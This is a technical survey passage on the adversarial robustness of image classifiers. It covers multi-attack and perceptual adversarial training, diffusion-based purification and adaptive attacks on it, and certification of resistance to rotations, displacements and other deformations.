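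## Can a model be trained to resist many kinds of change?

Norm-based training leaves a model vulnerable to other kinds of change, and the obvious remedy is to add those attacks to the training. Engstrom and colleagues did this for rotations and shifts. Resisting pixel changes, displacements and recolouring together is harder, because protecting a model against one kind of change can weaken its protection against another. Nobody can list in advance every change an attacker might try, either.

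### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh, whose *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* supplied the two-class example in the last section, compared two ways of training against $n$ perturbation sets $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$. Write $\ell_k$ for the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the set $\Delta_k$. The "max" and "average" objectives are then

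$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \ell_k\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell_k\Big].$$

The max and average methods both run every attack on every training image, so training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2 after the pixel attack and 3.0 after a rotation. The max method trains only on the rotated version, while the average method trains on both, with an average loss of 1.6.

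The two-class example shows a conflict between two norms as well as the one between L-infinity changes and shifts. Suppose the strong number nearly always equals the label, +1 or −1, and there are 10,000 weak numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. For class +1, the sum of the weak numbers averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7 percent of the time.

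An L-infinity attacker who can change every number by 0.04 moves that sum by 400 while barely changing the strong number. The sign of the sum is then correct only 2.3 percent of the time. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong number from +1 to −1 but moves the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can do better than a constant answer, averaged over the two attacks. They prove nearly the same result for L-infinity changes paired with shifts in position, with a bound that tightens as the number of positions the strong number can be moved to increases.

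Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on real images by training networks against L-infinity changes (0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10) and against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table counts an image as correct only if the network resisted both attacks. The last row gives the best possible result if training against one attack did not weaken resistance to the other.

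| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 82.9% | 65.2% |
| Both, max loss | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| No conflict | 91.4% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks therefore works fairly well, though robustness drops by five to eight points. On MNIST, accuracy on untouched digits fell only from 99.4 to 98.9 percent under the max loss. Both of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100 percent accuracy on their attacked training images, so the shortfall occurs only on new images, and more training data might reduce it.

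An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change, for example by using half of the rotation range and half of the pixel budget. Such mixtures lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 percent on MNIST and from 65.7 to 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered it much less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. A network that resists each of several attacks may still fail against a combination of them, particularly if one of the attacks moves pixels.

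Training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together failed on MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the network learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold, which defends well against an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to each pixel. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has no information about which way to change the pixels. The network therefore looked robust in training, but its accuracy was about 50 percent when Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need no gradients.

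Later work on several norms has mostly improved the search for damaging changes and reduced the computation needed for training. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), train with a single attack that tries a step under each norm and keeps the most damaging one. They suspect that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies would fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, but Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, so the objection seems not to apply to those results. Croce and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021), quickly fine-tune a network that is already robust instead of training one from scratch. Both methods train against changes within norm balls, not against displaced pixels.

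Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on four attacks together: L-infinity, L2, stAdv (which displaces pixels) and ReColorAdv (which applies one smooth change to an image's whole range of colours). Training on the largest of the four losses gave 40.0 percent accuracy under stAdv, and training on their average gave 20.3 percent. A network trained on stAdv alone reached 53.9 percent. Picking one attack at random for each training step takes far less computation, but it gave 1.2 percent accuracy under stAdv.

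*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to a much broader suite of 21 attacks, including attacks under three norms, a perceptual attack and many that change an image's meaning or appearance. Attacks used for training are no longer unforeseen, however strong they are, so accuracy against them can't show how the network would handle a new kind of change.

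### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of attacks with one larger set, containing every image that looks like the original. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, the feature-based distance from the stAdv studies:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2,\qquad \phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right).$$

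Here $\hat g_l(x)$ holds the outputs of layer $l$ in the network that supplies the features, scaled so that the vector of outputs at each position has unit length. Dividing by $\sqrt{w_lh_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height, keeps large layers from dominating the total. Shifting a stroke by one pixel can cause a large change in L2 but a small one in LPIPS, because the features that respond to the stroke change little.

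The perturbation set is then every image within an LPIPS distance $\epsilon$ of the original. There is no simple formula for pulling an image back into this set, so the main attack, LPA, uses a penalty instead. It maximises

$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. The penalty has the same shape as AdvGAN's hinge loss and is zero inside the limit. The attacker adjusts $\lambda$ until the result satisfies the limit. Perceptual adversarial training runs a faster version of this attack on each batch, without the search over $\lambda$ or the final correction, and then updates the network as in ordinary adversarial training.

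LPIPS uses features from the network being trained in one variant, and from AlexNet, a small and much older classifier, in the other. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, where "all four" counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the L-infinity, L2, stAdv and recolouring attacks.

| Training | No attack | stAdv | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
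| Recolouring only | 93.4% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four attacks, max loss | 84.0% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Both perceptual networks did better on stAdv and recolouring than the network trained on those attacks, although neither had trained on them. Perceptual training also took about a quarter as long. However, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which was 94.8 percent without any defence. On ImageNet-100, the own-features variant reduced that accuracy from 89.1 to 72.6 percent and scored 51.3 percent under stAdv and 45.1 percent under recolouring.

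The AlexNet variant beat the network trained on stAdv alone, but that network was a weak baseline. Training on stAdv with twice the displacement gave 76.1 percent, well above either perceptual network. The result also depends heavily on the LPIPS limit used in training. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal later halved that limit, accuracy on untouched images rose to 86.6 percent but accuracy under stAdv fell to 5.8 percent.

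LPIPS covers these attacks because it assigns similar distances to changes that people find similarly visible. Across the attacks in their perceptual study, Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between average LPIPS distance and how often people noticed a difference. But a correlation between averages allows exceptions, and because LPIPS uses a neural network, an attacker can search for them with gradients.

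Training doesn't cover altered images that look the same to people but lie far away in LPIPS, so an attacker can still use them. If an altered image looks like a different object but lies close in LPIPS, training teaches the network to keep the old, now incorrect label, as happened with the invariance attacks on MNIST. In the own-features variant, training could also lower the loss by making the features more sensitive, so that fewer images count as close, without improving the classifier. Adversarially trained encoders, such as the robust CLIP models in the last section, might provide a distance that is harder to manipulate.

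The 9.8 percent under LPA is a more immediate problem, because the attack doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the distance measure. That network was trained with an LPIPS limit of 1, and the attack used a limit of 0.5 and the same AlexNet features. The network therefore remained vulnerable to changes well within its training limit, probably because the quick attack used in training missed most of the worst images there.

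### Limiting how far the scores can vary

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, keep an ordinary norm-based attack and add a penalty meant to extend its protection. Their starting point is a quantity they call variation. For a network that computes features $h(x)$, it is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

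$$V(h,\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in\Delta(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

Suppose the defender trains against a set $S$ and the attacker uses a larger set $T$. If the loss and the final classification step change smoothly, Dai and colleagues prove that the expected adversarial loss on $T$ exceeds the loss on $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The defender doesn't know $T$, so the training penalises $V(h,S)$ instead:

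$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

In most experiments $h$ is the network's list of scores. The extra term compares two altered images with each other, while the usual term compares one altered image with the correct label. A network can give the right label throughout the ball even if its scores vary widely there, and that variation may lead to a wrong label just outside the ball.

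The next table gives accuracies before and after Dai and colleagues added the penalty. None of the networks was trained on stAdv, and an image counts as correct under stAdv only if the network also classified it correctly under the attack used in training. ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset, network and training attack | No attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.8% → 34.4% |
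| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L-infinity | 82.8% → 72.9% | 4.4% → 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, L-infinity | 85.9% → 72.7% | 2.3% → 25.3% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L2 | 88.9% → 85.2% | 1.3% → 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L2 | 60.9% → 51.5% | 1.8% → 5.1% |

The first row shows a large gain in robustness, with a loss of three points of ordinary accuracy. The last row shows a poor trade-off on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as the other two datasets: ordinary accuracy falls by more than nine points, and robustness rises by about three.

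The theory does not explain the gain on displaced images. The penalty leads to the bound only if some function limits $V(h,T)$ given $V(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for linear features and norm balls, but they do not prove it for neural networks or for displacement. They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose. The evidence for the gain is therefore the stAdv test, which uses one attack, whereas the L2 and L-infinity tests use all four attacks in AutoAttack. Flatter scores might partly hide the gradient that stAdv follows. A displacement attack that needs no gradients, such as STBA, could check this.

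The penalty can also be combined with perceptual training. At the smaller LPIPS limit, adding it raised accuracy under stAdv from 5.8 to 44.9 percent, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent and L-infinity accuracy from 38.8 to 31.4 percent. At the larger limit, it raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8 to 30.8 percent, and under PPGD, a version of PGD that works within an LPIPS limit, from 26.6 to 56.9 percent. Accuracy under stAdv fell from 64.5 to 61.8 percent.

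### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A purifier tries to remove the attacker's changes from an image before classification, without changing the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to each image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. This defence lowered the success rates of DiffAttack and IDATA. Chaowei Xiao, the first author of the stAdv and AdvGAN papers, co-wrote the DiffPure paper.

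At the setting used against stAdv, the noisy mixture is roughly 0.92 times the image plus 0.39 times the noise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean images become more alike as the noise grows. This result is about whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that any one image gets the right label. Too much noise also erases the object. In their tests, accuracy against stAdv was highest with about twice the diffusion time that worked best against L-infinity attacks.

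Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, which isn't trained on any attack, gave a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 88.2 percent accuracy on untouched images, 70.0 percent under L-infinity attack and 55.0 percent under stAdv. The stAdv figure was slightly better than that of a network trained on stAdv. They also note that DiffPure cleans images too slowly for real-time use and can't remove colour changes.

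These results depended on how well the attacker could compute gradients through the cleaning. A purifier runs a large network many times, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, but each numerical error makes the gradient less accurate. The added noise also means that the same image produces a different gradient each time. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several random runs.

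Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed ordinary gradients through a shortened version of the purification instead of using the adjoint method. DiffPure's accuracy under L-infinity attack fell from 74.4 to 46.8 percent. In their tests, PGD with EOT was much stronger than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack only reduced accuracy to 63.6 percent. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, obtained exact gradients by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and measured 45.8 percent accuracy. Doubling the number of attack steps or EOT runs made no further difference. *DiffAttack* (2023), which targets purifiers and is not the photograph-editing attack of the same name, also attributes the failure of earlier attacks to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness.

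Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) also repeated the stAdv test in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Using exact gradients and EOT, they measured 12.9 percent accuracy for DiffPure, compared with the original 55.0 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they used a Wide ResNet and the original test used a ResNet-50. But the change of classifier is unlikely to explain a drop of 42 points, since DiffPure's original L-infinity results for the two classifiers differed by little more than a point. In the same test, a perceptually trained network scored 39.7 percent. Networks trained on norm-bounded attacks scored 2.9 to 5.3 percent, so DiffPure still gave a little protection.

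Chen and colleagues instead used a diffusion model as the classifier. Their method adds noise to an image, gives the model each class label in turn, and picks the label with which the model predicts the noise best. It scored 93.55 percent both on untouched images and under the stAdv attack. A version that first adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model scored 89.9 and 89.5 percent, respectively.

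Such perfect resistance should arouse suspicion, especially because L-infinity attacks cut the first classifier's accuracy to 35.9 percent. Displacement may do little harm to this kind of classifier, or the search for harmful displacements may have failed. The attack on the second version used an approximate gradient, computed as if the adjustment left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues compared this approximation with exact gradients and found almost no difference, but memory limits restricted the comparison to one adjustment step, and the defence uses five.

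### Purifiers since DiffPure

ADBM, a purifier by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Its training uses only L-infinity attacks, so L1 and L2 changes are unseen. The evaluation uses adaptive attacks with exact gradients and EOT. The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and a strong L-infinity-trained network on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
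|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Purification protects more evenly across the norms, but against the L-infinity attack it does far worse than a network trained to resist that attack. The average gain over DiffPure is 4.4 points, but these tests are so slow that researchers commonly use only 512 images, which gives an accuracy near 50 percent a sampling error of about four points either way. Li and colleagues report similar gains on three other datasets, which makes the improvement more credible than the CIFAR-10 figures alone would.

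Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine several noise levels. Cleaning from heavy noise removes more of the attack but loses detail, while cleaning from light noise keeps the detail and some of the attack. If $u_c$ and $u_f$ are the two cleaned versions, TARO moves the image towards

$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much fine detail to restore. The basic method uses a diffusion model that has never seen attacked images, so every attack is unseen. The evaluation is adaptive and covers the complete defence, including the optimisation that runs inside the purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas show that attacks which skip the gradients of that inner optimisation can greatly overstate robustness, which adds to the doubt about Chen and colleagues' second classifier. TARO improves on earlier purifiers under L-infinity attack but has more difficulty with L2. Adding a model trained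 on attacked images helps, though the defence then depends partly on which attacks that model saw.

Two other papers also test purifiers against adaptive attacks. *NADD* (2026) uses EOT with 20 random runs and tests 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps, 20 EOT runs and exact gradients, at L-infinity and L2 limits. But it compares its purifier with adversarially trained networks using AutoAttack, which it says overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, so that comparison probably favours the purifier.

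Neither TARO's nor AMRM-Pure's main tests include an attack that moves pixels. TARO's tests do include DiffBreak, which makes smooth, perceptually guided changes that can cause standard diffusion purification to collapse, according to Wesego and Rooshenas. Resistance to such changes is encouraging, but DiffPure's fall from 55.0 to 12.9 percent under stAdv, a pixel-moving attack, is a good reason to test such attacks separately, with exact gradients.

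## Can resistance to deformations be proved?

An attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. DiffPure's accuracy under stAdv looked good until researchers attacked it with exact gradients. A certificate settles the matter for one image and one set of changes. It is a proof that

$$f(T_\kappa(x)) = f(x)\quad\text{for all }\kappa\in S,$$

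where $T_\kappa$ is a transformation such as rotation by $\kappa$ degrees and $S$ is the range the attacker may use.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified one ImageNet model on 30.4 percent of test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees. The paper's attacks left the model 37.8 percent accurate, so its robust accuracy is between those two figures. For each image that withstood the attacks but wasn't certified, either the proof was too coarse or the attacks were too weak.

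A grid search like that of Engstrom and colleagues cannot prove resistance to deformations, because infinitely many angles lie between the 31 it tests. The two main ways to certify resistance are to bound every output the network could produce and to take a majority vote over many random variants of the image.

### Bounding every possible output

In the first approach, a program calculates the lowest and highest values each score could take over the perturbation set. If the correct label's lowest score exceeds every other label's highest score, no change in the set can alter the answer. For an L-infinity ball, the program starts with an interval for each pixel, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and works out the resulting intervals layer by layer.

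Intervals describe an L-infinity ball exactly but describe rotations poorly. The angle of a rotation determines all the pixels together, but separate intervals let each pixel vary independently. They therefore include pictures in which one pixel has its value at 5 degrees and the next has its value at −5 degrees. If the network misclassifies any of these impossible pictures, the proof fails, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly.

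*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) kept the connection by bounding each pixel between two straight lines that depend on the angle $\varphi$. Its system, DeepG, first samples some angles and fits a line as closely as possible below the sampled values. In the paper's example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The closest line below these values is $1.07-0.9\varphi$.

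This line is not yet a valid bound, because the brightness may dip below it between the samples. DeepG therefore calculates a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between the brightness and the line can change with the angle. Within an interval of width $w$, the gap can differ from its value at the centre by at most $Lw/2$. The program splits the intervals until it has found the largest dip precisely enough. In the example, the dip is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the program lowers the line by 0.10. The resulting bound, $0.97-0.9\varphi$, holds at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. A separate verifier carries the lines for all the pixels through the network.

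Earlier programs bounded each step of the rotation separately, and the errors accumulated. When Li and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, an interval method certified 20.2 percent of images and DeepG certified 62.5 percent.

DeepG is slow, partly because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced these optimisations with a formula. The best line always touches at least one sampled point, because a line that touched none could be moved up to fit more closely. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore finds the best line through each point and keeps the best one. It also checks all the small intervals at once, which suits a graphics processor.

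Both programs certified 98 percent of MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 65 percent of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10 degrees. The networks correctly classified 98 percent of the unrotated digits and 74 percent of the unrotated CIFAR-10 images. DeepG took 211 seconds per digit and about 40 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, while Super-DeepG took 0.4 and 7.6 seconds. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG runs only on an ordinary processor. Each test used 100 images, so the 65 percent could be off by about nine points either way.

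The extra speed also makes the proofs more precise, because the program can split the range of angles into smaller pieces. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86 percent of digits when it handled 6 degrees at a time and 98 percent with 1 degree at a time. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead bounds each pixel with several lines. It certified 91 percent at 6 degrees, but took 28 seconds per image.

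Certification remains hard on larger tasks. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The network had no special training against rotation. A competing tool, FGV, certified 10 percent before it ran out of memory.

Other recent work extends the bounds to camera movement. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify classifiers against changes in the camera's position and angle when the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway. A flat surface seen from two positions gives two pictures related by a simple formula,

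$$u=\frac{H_{11}u_0+H_{12}v_0+H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0+H_{32}v_0+H_{33}},$$

with a similar one for $v$. The denominator produces perspective, and it complicates the proof because the formula breaks down where it reaches zero. The method assumes that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for scenes with depth too. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) moves from classifiers to control systems that act on what a camera sees, and allows several objects in the view to change in different ways.

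### Adding a smoothness limit to the proof

A flow field has two numbers for every pixel, so a program cannot divide its range into small pieces as it can with an angle. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, set two hard limits instead. No pixel may move more than $\delta$ in either direction, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most $\gamma$:

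$$\|\tau(p)\|_\infty\le\delta,\qquad \|\tau(p)-\tau(q)\|_\infty\le\gamma.$$

The second limit replaces stAdv's smoothness penalty.

Ruoss and colleagues use a tiny network that reads two pixels, $x_0=0$ and $x_1=0.5$, to show why the proof needs both limits. The network's answer is certain to be correct if $x_1-x_0-0.125$ stays above zero. With $\delta=0.5$, interpolation can raise $x_0$ to 0.25 and lower $x_1$ to 0.25. If both changes happen together, the expression equals −0.125 and the proof fails.

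Bounding the pixels by their horizontal displacements, $v$ for $x_0$ and $w$ for $x_1$, gives

$$x_0\le 0.125+0.25v,\qquad x_1\ge 0.5+0.5w,$$

$$x_1-x_0-0.125\ \ge\ 0.25+0.5w-0.25v.$$

The right-hand side still reaches −0.125 when $w=-0.5$ and $v=0.5$, so these bounds alone are not enough for a proof. The two pixels then take their colours from opposite directions, and a smoothness limit of $\gamma=0.25$ rules out this pair of values. The worst remaining case is $w=-0.5$ and $v=-0.25$, where the right-hand side equals 0.0625, so the proof succeeds. For a real image, the program applies the same limit to every pair of neighbouring pixels.

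The next table shows the share of 100 test images that Ruoss and colleagues certified using their most precise verifier, with a limit of five minutes per image. The networks are small and were trained for robustness. "Smooth" means $\gamma=0.01$.

| Largest displacement | MNIST, any field | MNIST, smooth | CIFAR-10, any field | CIFAR-10, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 97% | 99% | 47% | 70% |
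| 0.4 pixels | 89% | 98% | 38% | 67% |
| 0.5 pixels | 76% | 88% | 32% | 53% |

The values in the smooth columns are higher because those columns cover far fewer deformations. At $\gamma=0.01$, the displacements at the two ends of a 28-pixel row can differ by only 0.27 pixels, so most of these fields are close to plain shifts. All the limits are small compared with stAdv's displacements on MNIST, which probably averaged about 0.7 pixels.

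On a larger CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, the precise verifier certified 87 percent of images against shifts of up to 0.4 pixels without a smoothness limit, in about seven minutes each. Adding a smoothness limit of $\gamma=0.1$ raised this to 89 percent but increased the time to nearly 20 minutes per image. Ruoss and colleagues recommend other methods for rotations, which involve larger shifts than their method can handle. For example, turning an MNIST image by 10 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by more than 2 pixels.

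### Proof by majority vote

Randomised smoothing turns any network into a new classifier that comes with a proof. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

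Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the top label's share of the votes, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. The proof does not depend on the network's inner workings, so it applies to large models.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the same formula holds when the noise is added to a transformation instead of the pixels. The classifier then votes over randomly shifted copies of the image, and $R$ is a shift distance in pixels. The voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues worked much the same way but had no proof.

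Suppose the random shifts have a standard deviation of 2 pixels and the network labels at least 90 percent of the shifted copies "7". The other labels share at most 10 percent, so

$$R=\frac{2}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)=2\times1.28\approx2.6\text{ pixels}.$$

This number comes from the worst case, in which the 10 percent of shifts that fool the network all lie on one side, for example every shift more than 2.56 pixels to the right. When an attacker moves the image to the right, the centre of the random shifts moves with it. Once the centre reaches 2.56 pixels, half the shifted copies fool the network and "7" loses its majority. With any other arrangement of the errors, the attacker would have to move the image at least as far.

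The true vote share is unknown, so the program uses a sample to calculate a lower bound on it. Researchers commonly classify 100,000 copies and accept a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound on $p_A$ is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius in this example to about 7.6 pixels. Certifying a larger shift requires more noise, and the network must then recognise more heavily shifted copies.

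The proof assumes that shifts compose exactly, so that moving an image by 2 pixels and then by 3 gives the same result as moving it by 5. This holds for whole-pixel shifts if pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. Li and colleagues state that it also holds when the gap left by the shift is filled with a mirror image, but that appears to be wrong at the borders. Moving a photograph three columns to the right removes its last three columns, and moving it back fills their place with reflected ones. Small shifts lose nothing in MNIST digits with wide black margins.

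Whole-pixel shifts don't strictly need a vote, because a computer can try them all. Only 21, including no shift, lie within 2.56 pixels.

### Why rotations are harder

Rotations do not compose exactly on a pixel grid. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so turning an image by 15 degrees twice blurs it more than turning it by 30 degrees once. If an attacker has already rotated the image, the smoothed classifier votes over copies that have been blurred twice, and the formula's assumption fails.

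Li and colleagues get around this by going back to ordinary pixel noise. As the angle changes, the rotated image traces a path through the space of all images. Their program picks many angles along that path and uses smoothing to certify an L2 ball around the image at each one. It then proves that the balls cover the whole path by checking that

$$\max_{\alpha\in S}\ \min_i\ \|T_\alpha(x)-T_{\alpha_i}(x)\|_2 < R.$$

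To bound the left-hand side, the program compares images at many more angles between the chosen ones and computes a limit on how fast the distance can change, much as DeepG does. These comparisons take little compute because they do not involve the network. Together, the norm-ball certificates thus cover a set that no single useful norm ball could describe.

The pixel noise makes the images harder to recognise. Li and colleagues' ImageNet model classified 46.2 percent of unrotated photographs correctly, compared with 74.4 percent for an ordinary network. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unrotated photographs to 55.6 percent but reduced certified accuracy from 30.4 to 9.8 percent. Doubling the original noise lowered both figures, to 32.2 and 20.0 percent. The certified model has a guarantee that the ordinary network lacks, but under the strongest rotation attacks in the study it was only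 slightly more accurate, at 37.8 percent compared with 37.0 percent.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids double blurring by adding the noise to the angle before the computer draws the rotated image. The attacker's angle and the random angle add up, and the computer interpolates only once. This makes the proof much easier, but it assumes that the attacker can choose only the angle and that the defender still has the original picture, so it does not cover someone who rotates a photograph and uploads the result.

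The same approach works for other deformations described by a few numbers, including combinations of rotation, scaling and shifting. Alfarra and colleagues also applied it to flow fields, certifying 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 2 pixels. That radius limits all 1,024 pixel displacements together, so if every pixel moves equally, each can move at most a sixteenth of a pixel. They acknowledge that these certificates generally cover only imperceptible changes.

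The table compares certified accuracy against rotations.

| Method | Model | Dataset and range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | network supplied with DeepG | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 65% |
| Li and colleagues | smoothed network | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | smoothed ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 91.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | benchmark network from 2024 | TinyImageNet, ±5° | 18% |
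| Li and colleagues | smoothed network | ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | smoothed ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ±10° | 39% |

Alfarra and colleagues lead on CIFAR-10 at least partly because they assume a weaker attacker. Each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, unlike the bounding proofs, which are certain. Li and colleagues usually needed up to 200 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, far less than DeepG's 40 minutes but more than Super-DeepG's 7.6 seconds. They needed between 200 and 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

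Fischer and colleagues point out that most certificates for rotations need the original picture, while a classifier in use receives only the altered one. Norm-ball certificates avoid this problem. If the altered picture lies within $r$ of the original, the original also lies within $r$ of the altered picture, so a proof around the picture received covers the original. The same reasoning fails for rotations because turning the picture back does not restore the original. DeepG and similar methods can therefore measure how often a model resists rotation on a test set of known originals, but they cannot certify a picture that arrives already rotated. One of Fischer and colleagues' methods can, by bounding every original that could have produced the picture received, but it requires a lot of computation and its bounds are looser.

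### Images that no formula describes

Every certificate requires an explicitly defined perturbation set, such as a range of angles or a limit on displacement. The set of all images that a person would label a bird has no such definition, because a program that could decide exactly which images belong to it would already be a perfect bird classifier. Song and colleagues could therefore fool certified MNIST classifiers with newly generated digits without contradicting any proof.

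A generative model offers a partial answer, because it turns a simple set of latent codes into a complicated set of pictures. The codes on a straight line between $z_0$ and $z_1$, for instance, depend on a single number:

$$G\big((1-\lambda)z_0+\lambda z_1\big),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

A verifier can treat $\lambda$ much like an angle and bound the outputs of the generator and classifier together. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) does this for pairs of pictures that share attributes, and bounds how much of the line between them keeps those attributes. The calculation can test either the generator or the network that detects the attributes, provided the other is trusted.

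*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) goes further and defines a classifier's robustness over a whole class of images, using a separate generator for each class. The definition assumes that the generators usually produce realistic images and that similar codes give similar images. The evidence for the second assumption is an experiment in which a code was changed in small random steps to see how the image changed. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead trains the generator to give similar images for similar codes. Each training round takes two codes and a point between them, and penalises the generator if the image from the middle point lies off the shortest path between the other two images.

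These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so a bird in a pose it never produces remains uncertified. A generator can also produce an image of the wrong class, as happened with many of the 1s in Song and colleagues' attack. If an image generated as a 1 looks like a 7, a certificate that the classifier will always label it a 1 guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

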